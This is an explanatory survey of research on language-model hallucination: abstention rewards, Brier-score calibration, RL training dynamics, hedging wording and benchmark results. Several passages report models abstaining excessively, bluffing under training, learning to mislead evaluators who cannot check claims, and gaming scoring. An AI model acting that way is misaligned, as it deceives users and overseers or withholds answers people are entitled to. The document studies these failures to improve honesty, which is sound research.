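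"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) argues that more tests for hallucination won't solve the problem as long as the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. It proposes that each question in those benchmarks state a confidence target, *t*. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and explain that a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalties for targets of 50%, 75% and 90% are therefore 1, 3 and 9 points. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but that penalty would correspond to a target of 67%.) Some school exams, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have also penalized wrong answers and told candidates so.

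Stating the target makes the comparison between models fairer. If the penalty is secret, the winner depends on its size, with a high penalty favoring cautious models and a low one favoring bold models. If the question states the penalty, one model can do best at every setting by adjusting how readily it answers. Testers can check this adjustment by comparing the model's accuracy and error rate at different targets, without asking it for a probability.

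The proposal changes developers' incentives, but it doesn't show that a model can reach the new target. A model that can't distinguish answers that are 60% likely to be correct from those that are 90% likely will score poorly, however clearly the penalty is explained in the question.

### Scoring the confidence a model states

A model can also attach a probability to its answer. Suppose it states a confidence *q*, and the grader subtracts (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong. This penalty is called the Brier score. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average penalty is

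*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, and the term before it is smallest when *q* = *p*. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance. If that chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

This works because the grader squares the error. If it subtracted the plain difference, 1 − *q* for a right answer or *q* for a wrong one, a model with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.42 on average by stating 70% and only 0.30 by stating 100%, so it would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

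The Brier score also rewards discrimination, which means stating higher confidence on questions the model is more likely to get right. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 10% chance on the other half. Stating 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives an expected penalty of 0.25 per question, compared with 0.09 for stating 90% on the first half and 10% on the second.

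Used alone, this penalty has a loophole, because a model can answer every question with nonsense, state 0% confidence and lose nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed it by adding the Brier score to the usual point for a correct answer:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states its true chance *p* of being right receives an average reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². Nonsense earns 0 and an answer more likely to be right earns more, so the reward encourages the model both to find the best answer and to report its confidence honestly.

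Some rules that reward truthful probabilities lack this property. If the penalty were logarithmic instead of squared, an honest guess with a 10% chance of being right would earn −0.23 points on average, while deliberate nonsense would earn 0.

In the experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made models' stated confidence less reliable, while the combined reward improved it without lowering accuracy, including on kinds of questions not in the training set.

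A model trained this way still answers every question, even when it says it is only 5% sure. But whoever uses it can hide answers below a chosen confidence, such as 50% for trivia and 95% for drug doses, without retraining the model. A model trained with a single penalty has learned one threshold for both kinds of question.

### Three scores instead of two

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest reward for abstention: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. It used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to each question. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

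Suppose a model answers a question about Vänern eight times, giving six correct answers and saying "I don't know" twice. The abstentions score 0, below the average of 0.75, so training discourages them. Asked for Zdan's birthday, the model gives six wrong dates and says "I don't know" twice. The average is now −0.75, so training encourages the abstentions. If wrong answers and abstentions both scored −1, all eight replies about Zdan would score the same and the model would learn nothing from them.

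The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. They did this both with and without documents from a search. These are Llama's averages over the four sets, in per cent:

| Training | Correct, no documents | Wrong, no documents | "I don't know", no documents | Correct, with documents | Wrong, with documents | "I don't know", with documents |
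|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only prompting | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Three-score reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most correct answers and almost no "I don't know" responses. Without documents, switching to the three-score reward lowered the share of correct answers by 5.7 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 42.8 points. R-Tuning, which trains on labels made from the model's own results, produced about as many abstentions as the three-score reward, but many more wrong answers and fewer correct ones. The model trained with three scores was therefore much better at choosing when to abstain.

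The loss of correct answers was greater on questions that require combining several facts. On MuSiQue, a set of such questions, when Qwen answered without documents, its wrong answers fell from 76.7% to 5.3%, but its correct answers fell by more than half, from 7.9% to 3.6%. It answered "I don't know" to the other 91%.

The gains carried over to school mathematics problems, a different kind of task that was not in the training set. Llama's correct answers rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, and its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. The R-Tuning version responded "I don't know" to 91.3% of the problems and solved only 2.4%.

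Wei and colleagues also tried other scores for "I don't know". A score of −0.5 lowers the threshold for answering to 25%, and a score of 0.5 raises it to 75%. The model's behaviour on CRAG with documents changed as this predicts:

| Score for "I don't know" | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
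| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining strikes the best balance, but they judge this by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, which also gives abstentions a value of 0. If an abstention were worth half a point, the model in the last row would win by 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

### The model's limits move during training

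Wei and colleagues added labels like those in the previous section to the reward, and the results got slightly worse. They drew 256 answers to each training question, marked the question as unknown if all of them were wrong, and gave a full point for "I don't know" on the unknown questions. On CRAG, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones fell from 37.2 to 32.7 points. The researchers suspect that the labels went out of date as the model learned.

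Direct preference optimization has a similar weakness, because it trains on stored pairs of replies, and it reached 6.8 points. Creating new pairs from the updated model raised the result to 28.0 by the third round, but it fell to 19.0 in the fourth. Scoring fresh answers throughout training raised it to 37.2.

The grader also has to recognize correct answers. When the researchers replaced the language model grader with a simple rule, the model being trained abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right. A likely reason is that the rule rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. If a model is right 80% of the time but the grader accepts only half of its correct answers, it gains a point 40% of the time and loses one 60% of the time. It then scores higher by saying "I don't know", even when it knows the answer.

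### A penalty that silences the model

Chow's rule applies to each question separately, but training a model on one question also changes how it responds to others. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows how this can make a model abstain on almost everything or almost nothing.

For their abstention experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They prompted it to write "I don't know" if it wasn't sure. Before training, it abstained on 2% of the test problems, and 70.1% of the answers it gave to training problems were right.

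Treating all problems alike, answering pays on average as long as the penalty is below

λ* = *p*/(1 − *p*) = 0.701/0.299 = 2.34.

The researchers trained the model for 100 steps with penalties above and below this critical value. They used two runs for the lowest and highest penalties and one for each of the others.

| Penalty | Chance of being right needed to answer | "I don't know" after training |
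|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (a quarter of λ*) | 37% | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 (0.8 × λ*) | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 (1.25 × λ*) | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 (4 × λ*) | 90% | at least 99% in both runs |

If the model had applied Chow's rule to each problem, it would have abstained on a few more problems with each higher penalty. Instead, the three lower penalties made little difference, and the model still answered most problems on which it had been below the threshold. At the highest penalty, it underclaimed to the point of not answering at all, even on the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

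Their explanation is that training on one problem also changes the response to others. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting problem A right and a 50% chance of getting problem B right, and training always shifts its chance of saying "I don't know" equally on both. With a penalty of 2 for a wrong answer, answering A earns 0.7 on average and answering B loses 0.5. The total is +0.2, so the model learns to answer both, although it should abstain on B. With a penalty of 3, answering A earns 0.6 and answering B loses 1.0. The total is −0.4, so the model learns to abstain on both, although it should answer A.

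The paper puts this in general terms. In a group of *n* replies, let *h* be the model's chance of answering question *i* and *p* its chance of being right if it does. The group's average push towards answering is then

(*n* − 1) × *h*ᵢ(1 − *h*ᵢ) × (*p*ᵢ(1 + λ) − λ).

The middle factor is largest when the model answers half the time and is zero when it always or never answers. The last factor is the average score for answering. The change in the response to a given question is the sum of the pushes from all questions, each weighted by how strongly its question is linked to the given one in the model. If all the links are equally strong, every response shifts in the same direction.

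Bottman and Oblomkov measured such links in models that judged logic puzzles or computer programs. Training a model on one kind of item changed its verdicts on the other kind almost as much as on the kind it was trained on. They didn't measure the links between the mathematics problems, so the explanation for the abstention results is an inference from those other tasks. The links can't have been perfectly uniform, because the model abstained more often on hard problems. With the penalty of 2.93, it abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts and on 1% of the rest, which is still far less selective than Chow's rule requires.

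### Why it is a race

It is surprising that the model kept answering in the run with a penalty of 2.93, because it started at 70% accuracy and needed 75% for answering to score better than skipping. It kept answering because its accuracy on the problems it answered rose past 75% within 40 steps. Part of that rise could come from skipping hard problems, but accuracy also rose from 71% to 79% in a run with the lowest penalty, where the model hardly skipped any.

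With the highest penalty, accuracy rose to 77% and 80% in the two runs, short of the 90% needed. The model then stopped answering, and so stopped improving. It ends up answering rather than abstaining only if it improves enough at the task before the penalty suppresses its attempts.

The researchers tested this idea more rigorously with logic puzzles, in which a model had to say whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules. When the statement didn't follow, the model could bluff by saying that it did, which earned a guaranteed reward, or give the honest verdict with supporting evidence, which earned a larger reward but only if a program accepted the evidence. The bluff is the safe option here, whereas with the mathematics problems the safe option is "I don't know".

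The researchers set the rewards so that honest verdicts initially received 5% less than bluffs on average. In four runs, the share of honest verdicts fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% as the model's evidence improved. In four control runs, the researchers rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start but no extra reward for better evidence. The share of honest verdicts fell to 1% or less in all four. A small model of the race between declining honesty and improving evidence, fitted to other runs, correctly predicted that the first four runs would recover and the control runs wouldn't.

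A larger reward for honesty isn't always better. When two models judged whether programs contained bugs, a very high reward for finding a bug taught them to report bugs in correct programs more often. After training, the share of correct programs they judged correct fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other.

A model that training has silenced or taught to bluff may still have the information it no longer reports. In ten runs on the easier logic puzzles that ended in near-total bluffing, a simple classifier fitted before training could still use the models' internal activity to tell true statements from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

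As a remedy, they propose starting with generous rewards for honest attempts and making them stricter once the model has improved. On harder logic puzzles, a model trained this way gave at least 67% honest verdicts throughout three runs. The same model trained on the stricter rewards from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, and recovered to at most 47% by the end. For abstention, this would mean starting with a low penalty for wrong answers and raising it as accuracy improves, but they didn't test that.

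### How general is the all-or-nothing result?

Experiments by Wei and colleagues suggest that models can do better than this. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B without documents answered 30.6% of CRAG questions correctly and 48.1% wrongly, so 39% of its answers were right. By the formula above, its critical penalty was about 0.64. The actual penalty was 1, which should have pushed the model towards abstaining on every question. Instead, after training, it abstained on 66%, answered 24.9% correctly and answered 8.7% wrongly, so about three quarters of its answers were right.

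One possible reason is that the questions a model can answer are easier to distinguish from those it can't when they ask for facts than when they are school mathematics problems. A model has usually either learned a person's birthday or not, and familiar and unfamiliar names produce different internal activity. A small model may slip on any calculation, so there are fewer signs of which answers will be wrong. The two experiments also differ in model size, training method and penalty size, so this explanation remains untested.

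Other studies have found excessive abstention. Bottman and Oblomkov cite *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025), in which a model temporarily abstained too often under one penalty and abstained on everything under a harsher one. They also cite *KARL* (Gao and colleagues, 2026), which found that a fixed three-score reward can make early over-abstention persist, so it lets the model explore before teaching it when to abstain. One comparison method in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* keeps the reward for a safe fallback in proportion to the model's current success rate during training.

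GRPO can also change the threshold, because its standard version divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. Suppose a wrong answer loses 9 points, and seven of eight replies are "I don't know" while one is an answer. After the division, a right answer counts as +2.65 and a wrong one as −2.65. Training then favors answering whenever the model is right more than half of the time, although the developer intended a threshold of 90%. Bottman and Oblomkov left out the division for this reason. The three-score experiments used it, but with a penalty of 1, for which the threshold is 50% anyway.

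### A model that never abstains

Reinforcement learning can only reward replies the model writes. If a model says "I don't know" once in 100 replies, a group of eight replies contains at least one such answer about 8% of the time. If it says so once in 1,000 replies, this falls to 0.8%. If it never says so, rewarding abstention has no effect.

Developers can make "I don't know" more common by offering it as a reply in the prompt, as the mathematics experiment did, or by first fine-tuning the model on a few examples. The examples only have to get the model to give this reply sometimes, since it can then learn from the rewards when to give it. But a model that abstains too often at the start rarely attempts an answer that could earn a point.

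### Graders who can't check

Many questions have no reference answer, so developers rely on people's judgement or on a model that predicts it. Someone who can't check a date may prefer it to "I don't know" because it looks more helpful. Suppose raters catch only a quarter of wrong answers. Each one they catch loses 3 points, and the rest earn 1 point each, the same as a right answer. A wrong answer then scores 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 on average, the same as "I don't know", so guessing scores better on average whenever the model has any chance of being right. If raters caught every error, the same penalty would make guessing better only when that chance was above 75%.

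Training can teach a model to write errors that are harder to catch. Bottman and Oblomkov cite two earlier studies in which models trained on feedback from evaluators who couldn't fully check a claim learned to mislead those evaluators. A higher penalty for errors helps only with the ones raters notice. Rewards for abstention are therefore most reliable when a program or a reference answer can settle whether the model was right, which is possible for only some of the questions people ask.

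### Reasoning training can undo it

Developers teach models to reason at length largely by rewarding correct final answers to mathematics and programming problems. This reward is again the case λ = 0. In AbstentionBench, the collection of 20 sets of mostly unanswerable questions, Kirichenko and colleagues found that this training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science.

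Right-or-wrong rewards plausibly discourage models from admitting ignorance. In the *TruthRL* experiments, they reduced Llama's abstention rate from 14.8% to zero when it answered without documents. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) also found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to decline unanswerable mathematics problems. Adding such problems to the training set, and rewarding refusals only on them, restored the models' tendency to decline.

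That remedy teaches a model to spot faulty problems. It doesn't reward "I don't know" on a sound problem that the model can't solve, so the model may guess on such problems as readily as before. A reward for that case has to depend on the model's own failures, as the three-score reward does.

### Rewarding honesty separately

Training a model to score well on its answers can also distort what it reports about them. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (OpenAI, 2025) tried to prevent this by rewarding the answer and the report separately. After GPT-5 Thinking gave its main answer, the researchers asked it for a "confession", a second text about whether the answer had followed instructions and where it fell short. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and admitting a mistake did not lower the main answer's score.

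The tests covered made-up facts, disobeyed instructions, scheming and attempts to cheat the scoring. The model often admitted faults in its main answer, and training made these confessions modestly more honest.

A confession can help with factual errors only if the model has some sign that its answer might be wrong. A model that guessed Zdan's birthday could admit to guessing, but one that learned the wrong date from an unreliable web page may honestly report that it made no mistake. The confession also comes after the answer, so a reader who sees only the answer still gets a confidently stated false date.

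## Whether to abstain or to hedge, and what current assistants do

A model that is unsure of a date can decline to give it, or give it with a hedge such as "I think". The labels and rewards described so far mostly train a model to decline. Yona and colleagues argue that declining withholds too many correct answers, and that a model should answer more often, in words that match its uncertainty.

They limit the argument to short factual questions that a model answers without a search engine. They credit most progress on such questions to models learning more facts. They suspect that it is inherently difficult for a model to recognize what it doesn't know, because the internal signals that accompany right and wrong answers overlap too much.

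### What abstaining costs

To show the drawback, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 75% of them right. They gave each answer a confidence score, usually a higher one if it was right, and adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated. The scores still separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose the model declines every question on which its confidence is below a threshold, and a developer raises the threshold until wrong answers fall from 25% of all questions to 5%. For every 100 questions, the results are as follows:

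| | Model answers everything | Model declines when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 75 | 36 |
| **Wrong** | 25 | 5 |
| **Declined** | 0 | 59 |

The model has discarded 52% of its correct answers, yet 5 of the 41 answers it still gives are wrong.

The loss follows from the simulation's formulas. Before calibration, which changes the confidences but not their order, a threshold of τ keeps a share 1 − τ^1.8 of the right answers and (1 − τ)^1.3 of the wrong ones. Keeping only a fifth of the wrong answers requires a τ of about 0.71, which keeps about 46% of the right ones, close to the simulation's 48%.

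The better a model distinguishes its correct answers from its wrong ones, the fewer correct answers it loses by abstaining. At an AUROC of 0.85, the model would lose about 28% of its correct answers, and the loss would fall below 5% only at an AUROC of about 0.95. Most of the published AUROCs that Yona and colleagues collected for realistic factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85, although many come from models that are now old.

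More knowledge also reduces the share of correct answers a model loses by abstaining. By the same formulas, a model that starts with 10% wrong answers discards only about 20% of its correct ones to reach 5%, even if it is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

One objection is that models may contain a better signal of truth that nobody has learned to read yet. Gekhman and colleagues found hidden knowledge in models' internal activity, which gives this some support. Yona and colleagues welcome the search for such a signal but doubt that one exists for the whole range of rare facts, since classifiers trained to detect true statements often fail on new kinds of statements.

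### Wording that matches the model's own uncertainty

Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. If it declines all 100 questions, the user loses the 60 right answers. If it answers them all without hedging, the user gets 40 confident errors. If it gives all 100 answers with a suitable hedge, the user gets the 60 right answers and a warning that covers the 40 wrong ones. Yona and colleagues therefore propose reserving the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states with confidence. They compare a good model to a doctor whom patients trust because she distinguishes a diagnosis from a hunch.

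Their goal is faithful uncertainty. "I am uncertain" should mean that the model might well give a conflicting answer if someone asked again. For an answer *A*, they define

confidence(*A*) = 1 − share of repeated answers that contradict *A*

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness(*A*) − confidence(*A*)|.

Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to an answer based only on how the model words it. Suppose a model gives 1 January as Zdan's birthday, and nine of ten further attempts give other dates, so its confidence is 0.1. If it states the date without hedging, with a decisiveness of 1, its faithfulness is 0.1. If it adds that the date is little more than a guess, and readers take that to mean a 20% chance of being right, its decisiveness is 0.2 and its faithfulness is 0.9.

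Yona and colleagues consider faithful uncertainty more achievable than detecting errors, because a model needs only information about itself. The experiments by Yax and colleagues support this. On unfamiliar topics, the confidence of trained models followed the consistency of their answers more closely than their accuracy. The models failed at predicting accuracy, but faithful uncertainty requires confidence to follow consistency.

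The definition gives an awkward result when a model is consistently wrong. If the model has learned a false birthday from a web page and repeats it in all ten attempts, its confidence is 1, so "I'm certain it's 3 July" is perfectly faithful and a hedge would lower the score. Yona and colleagues accept this and call such errors "honest mistakes". They still count them as hallucinations and say that only more knowledge can remove them.

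The reply is consistent, but it limits what a user can conclude from a confident answer. "I'm certain" means only that the model would give the same answer again. In the earlier example of an unfamiliar field, a fifth of a model's consistent answers were wrong, and faithful wording would present even those as certain.

A model could also learn to imitate faithful uncertainty without tracking what it knows, for example by hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. Yona and colleagues call this a fundamental risk. The model's hedging would then depend on the topic, like hedging copied from human writers.

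A model that can use a search engine still needs some measure of its own confidence. Without one, it will look up facts it has already learned or fail to look up those it lacks. It also needs that measure to decide whether to rely on a document that contradicts what it has learned.

### Prompting and training for faithful wording

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) measured how faithfully the wording of 16 models' answers reflected the models' confidence on ten sets of questions. They averaged faithfulness over all levels of confidence, so that a model couldn't score well just by being sure of nearly everything. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5, because its faithfulness at each level equals its confidence.

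Without special instructions, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and many hardly hedged. Telling them to express uncertainty helped, and the exact wording mattered little. With the best of several simple prompts for each set of questions, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62.

The researchers then had a language model write longer instructions, which described the assistant as highly aware of its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedges. On the factual questions of PopQA, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 0.57 with a simple instruction to 0.75 with the longer ones. The examples of hedges alone raised it to about 0.69, roughly two thirds of the gain. Human judges preferred the answers from the longer instructions 83% of the time.

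A score of 0.75 doesn't show on its own that a model hedges in the right places. A model that worded every answer as a fifty-fifty guess would get the same score, because its wording would be off by 0.5 at both ends of the scale and by nothing in the middle, or 0.25 on average.

Reinforcement learning has produced higher scores. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained small open models to attach a numerical confidence to each sentence. The reward was higher when this confidence matched the consistency of the model's answers, and it also depended on whether the answers were correct.

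The new element is that the model also predicts how well its stated confidences match. Training compares this prediction with the actual share of sentences that match:

*Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

If an answer is more faithful than the average of its group, training multiplies that advantage by 1 + *Z*. Suppose two answers are each 0.2 above average, and 90% of the sentences match in both. If the model predicted 90% for the first answer, *Z* is 1 and the advantage becomes 0.4. If it predicted 40% for the second, *Z* is 0.75 and the advantage becomes 0.35. Training therefore favours the answer whose quality the model judged more accurately.

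The researchers trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested on ten sets, including mathematics. The table shows average faithfulness on a revised version of the earlier scale.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No special method | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith instructions | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
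| Reinforcement learning with the model's self-judgment | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| The same, with the numbers turned into words | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen, whereas the MetaFaith instructions lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points. With those instructions, the much larger GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.61 and 0.70 for faithfulness. The trained models were about equally faithful at every level of confidence, so they were not hedging everything by the same amount.

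However, these models learned to state numbers, and a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, turned the numbers into hedges. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to report how consistent its answers are, but not that it can choose the right words itself.

### Whether a model's hedges have a fixed meaning

A reader could cope with a model that uses "perhaps" differently from people, as long as it always uses the word the same way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models use such phrases consistently. For each phrase, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that contained it, again measured by the consistency of repeated answers.

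Within one set of questions, these averages predicted the confidence behind new sentences fairly well, with a typical error of 8 to 16 percentage points. Across different sets, the typical error was 12 to 29 points. GPT-5's error rose from 11 to 26 points, so a reader who had learned what its hedges mean in one subject would often misread them in another.

Most models kept their phrases in a similar order from one set to the next, but Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When they left out that category, the average rank correlation between sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For models like these, whether an answer is hedged is much more informative than whether the hedge is "probably" or "possibly".

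A user also wants to know whether hedged answers are more often wrong. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, converted hedges into numbers using human ratings and compared them with other signals. These are the AUROCs for GPT-5 mini:

| Signal | SimpleQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, no instruction to hedge | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Wording, with an instruction to hedge | 0.81 | 0.67 |
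| Confidence stated as a number | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.73 | 0.81 |

On PopQA, the model's wording left out much of the information available in its numbers and repeated answers. The result on SimpleQA may be better partly because GPT-5 mini often abstains on those questions, and Tao and colleagues counted "I don't know" as zero confidence.

### How readers take a hedge

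Words of doubt are vague even between people. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. People can still communicate doubt because each speaker tends to use such words consistently, and listeners can take into account who is speaking. Ulmer and colleagues therefore want models to follow human norms more closely, an approach they call *anthropomimetic uncertainty*. In their view, a model should use similar phrases for similar probabilities, adapt to the user's knowledge and tolerance for risk, and explain why it is unsure.

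They don't want models to seem more human. They reason that people will treat a chatbot somewhat like a person anyway, so its doubts should be ones people can interpret. A bare percentage is not always better, since "65%" suggests a precision the model may not have.

Readers may also assume that an assistant hedges for the same reasons a person would. If it writes "you might want to check the total", an accountant may take this as tact and conclude that the total is wrong, or take it as a routine disclaimer and ignore it. Models have picked up some of these human habits, since they hedged more when addressing a monarch. In the same experiment, changing the social setting also changed how well their expressed confidence matched their accuracy, although the questions stayed the same.

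Ulmer and colleagues make their strongest case for consistency, which makes a hedge easier to interpret. Their case for politeness and deference is weaker, because these would make a model sound more natural but leave the reader guessing whether a hedge expresses doubt. If a model said "I think" only when it was uncertain, it would speak less like a person and be more useful for that reason.

Experiments show that the choice of words affects what readers do. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people to answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using any sources they liked. Most also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. For some participants, half of the replies began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for others, with an impersonal one such as "There is uncertainty,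 but it seems".

People who saw the first-person hedges agreed with the system less often, had less confidence in it and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. They seem to have done better because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. The impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. This doesn't establish that "I" makes the difference, because two nearly equal effects can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance.

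Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged reply was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The benefit came from making people more careful with a system that was wrong half the time. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, randomly placed hedges would mostly cast doubt on correct answers, and readers might learn to ignore the hedges.

Leaving out a hedge also affects how much readers rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, along with the opening words of an AI agent's reply. Participants relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time after expressions of certainty, and just as often after a plain opening such as "The answer is". After an expression of doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A model that never writes "I'm certain" can therefore still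 mislead people by stating a guess plainly.

In a 50-round game with feedback, five confidently worded errors in the first 20 rounds lowered players' scores even in later rounds, when the agent's wording was reliable again. Zhou and colleagues also found that people who rate text for model training tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty. Training on these ratings teaches a model to make unhedged statements, which readers trust too much.

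### What current assistants do

Yona and colleagues support their claim about knowledge with results from SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the SimpleQA questions. Most leading models answered nearly every question and made many errors. The models that made fewer errors declined far more questions and gave fewer correct answers. No model combined many correct answers with few errors.

Newer models behave differently. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining does not change the score. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. A model with a rate of 50% answers half of those questions wrongly and declines or only partly answers the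 rest.

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Claude 4.1 Opus led because it made few errors, while models from OpenAI and xAI ranked high because they gave more correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a net score of 13, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

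The next table separates the three kinds of outcome for five models. The share of wrong answers is accuracy minus the net score, so the figures are approximate. Four of the models were tested on the original version, and Claude Fable 5.2 was tested on version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
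| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 41% | 5% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

The change from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 mostly fits the view of Yona and colleagues. In results published by Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.1 failed to answer 33% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 73% of those, or about 24% of all questions. Fable 5.2 failed to answer 21% correctly. If it had guessed as readily as Fable 5.1, it would have given wrong answers to about 15% of all questions, but it did so on 12%. Of the 12-point fall in wrong answers, about 9 points therefore come from knowing more and 3 from holding back more often. This split is rough because of the change of version.

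By contrast, Artificial Analysis found that accuracy hardly changed between the two Gemini models, but wrong answers fell by almost half. Nearly all of the improvement came from declining to answer more often. GPT-5.5 was slightly more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Artificial Analysis gave it a net score of 20, compared with Gemini's 33, because it guessed much more.

This is good evidence that recent models differ in how they handle the limits of their knowledge, and that developers can reduce errors without increasing the number of correct answers. It doesn't prove that Gemini 3.1 Pro withheld only wrong answers. The model may have learned more facts than its predecessor and withheld some of them, which would leave its accuracy unchanged.

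Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, go further. On version 1.1, their hallucination rate is only 4%, meaning they give a wrong answer to 4% of the questions they don't answer correctly. A low rate is not impressive by itself, because a model that declined every question would score 0%, and a model with about a billion parameters reached 1% on the original version.

At the setting with the 4% rate, Gemini 4 Carbon's net score can't be above 64, because three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 hold the top places in the published rankings with 67, 65 and 64. Gemini 4 Carbon gives so few wrong answers at this setting that its accuracy can be only slightly higher than its net score. Its accuracy must therefore be below about 66%, at least 13 points less than Fable's 79%. It may be unable to answer more questions correctly, or it may be declining some that it could. Testers could check by making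 it answer every question it declined and counting how many it gets right.
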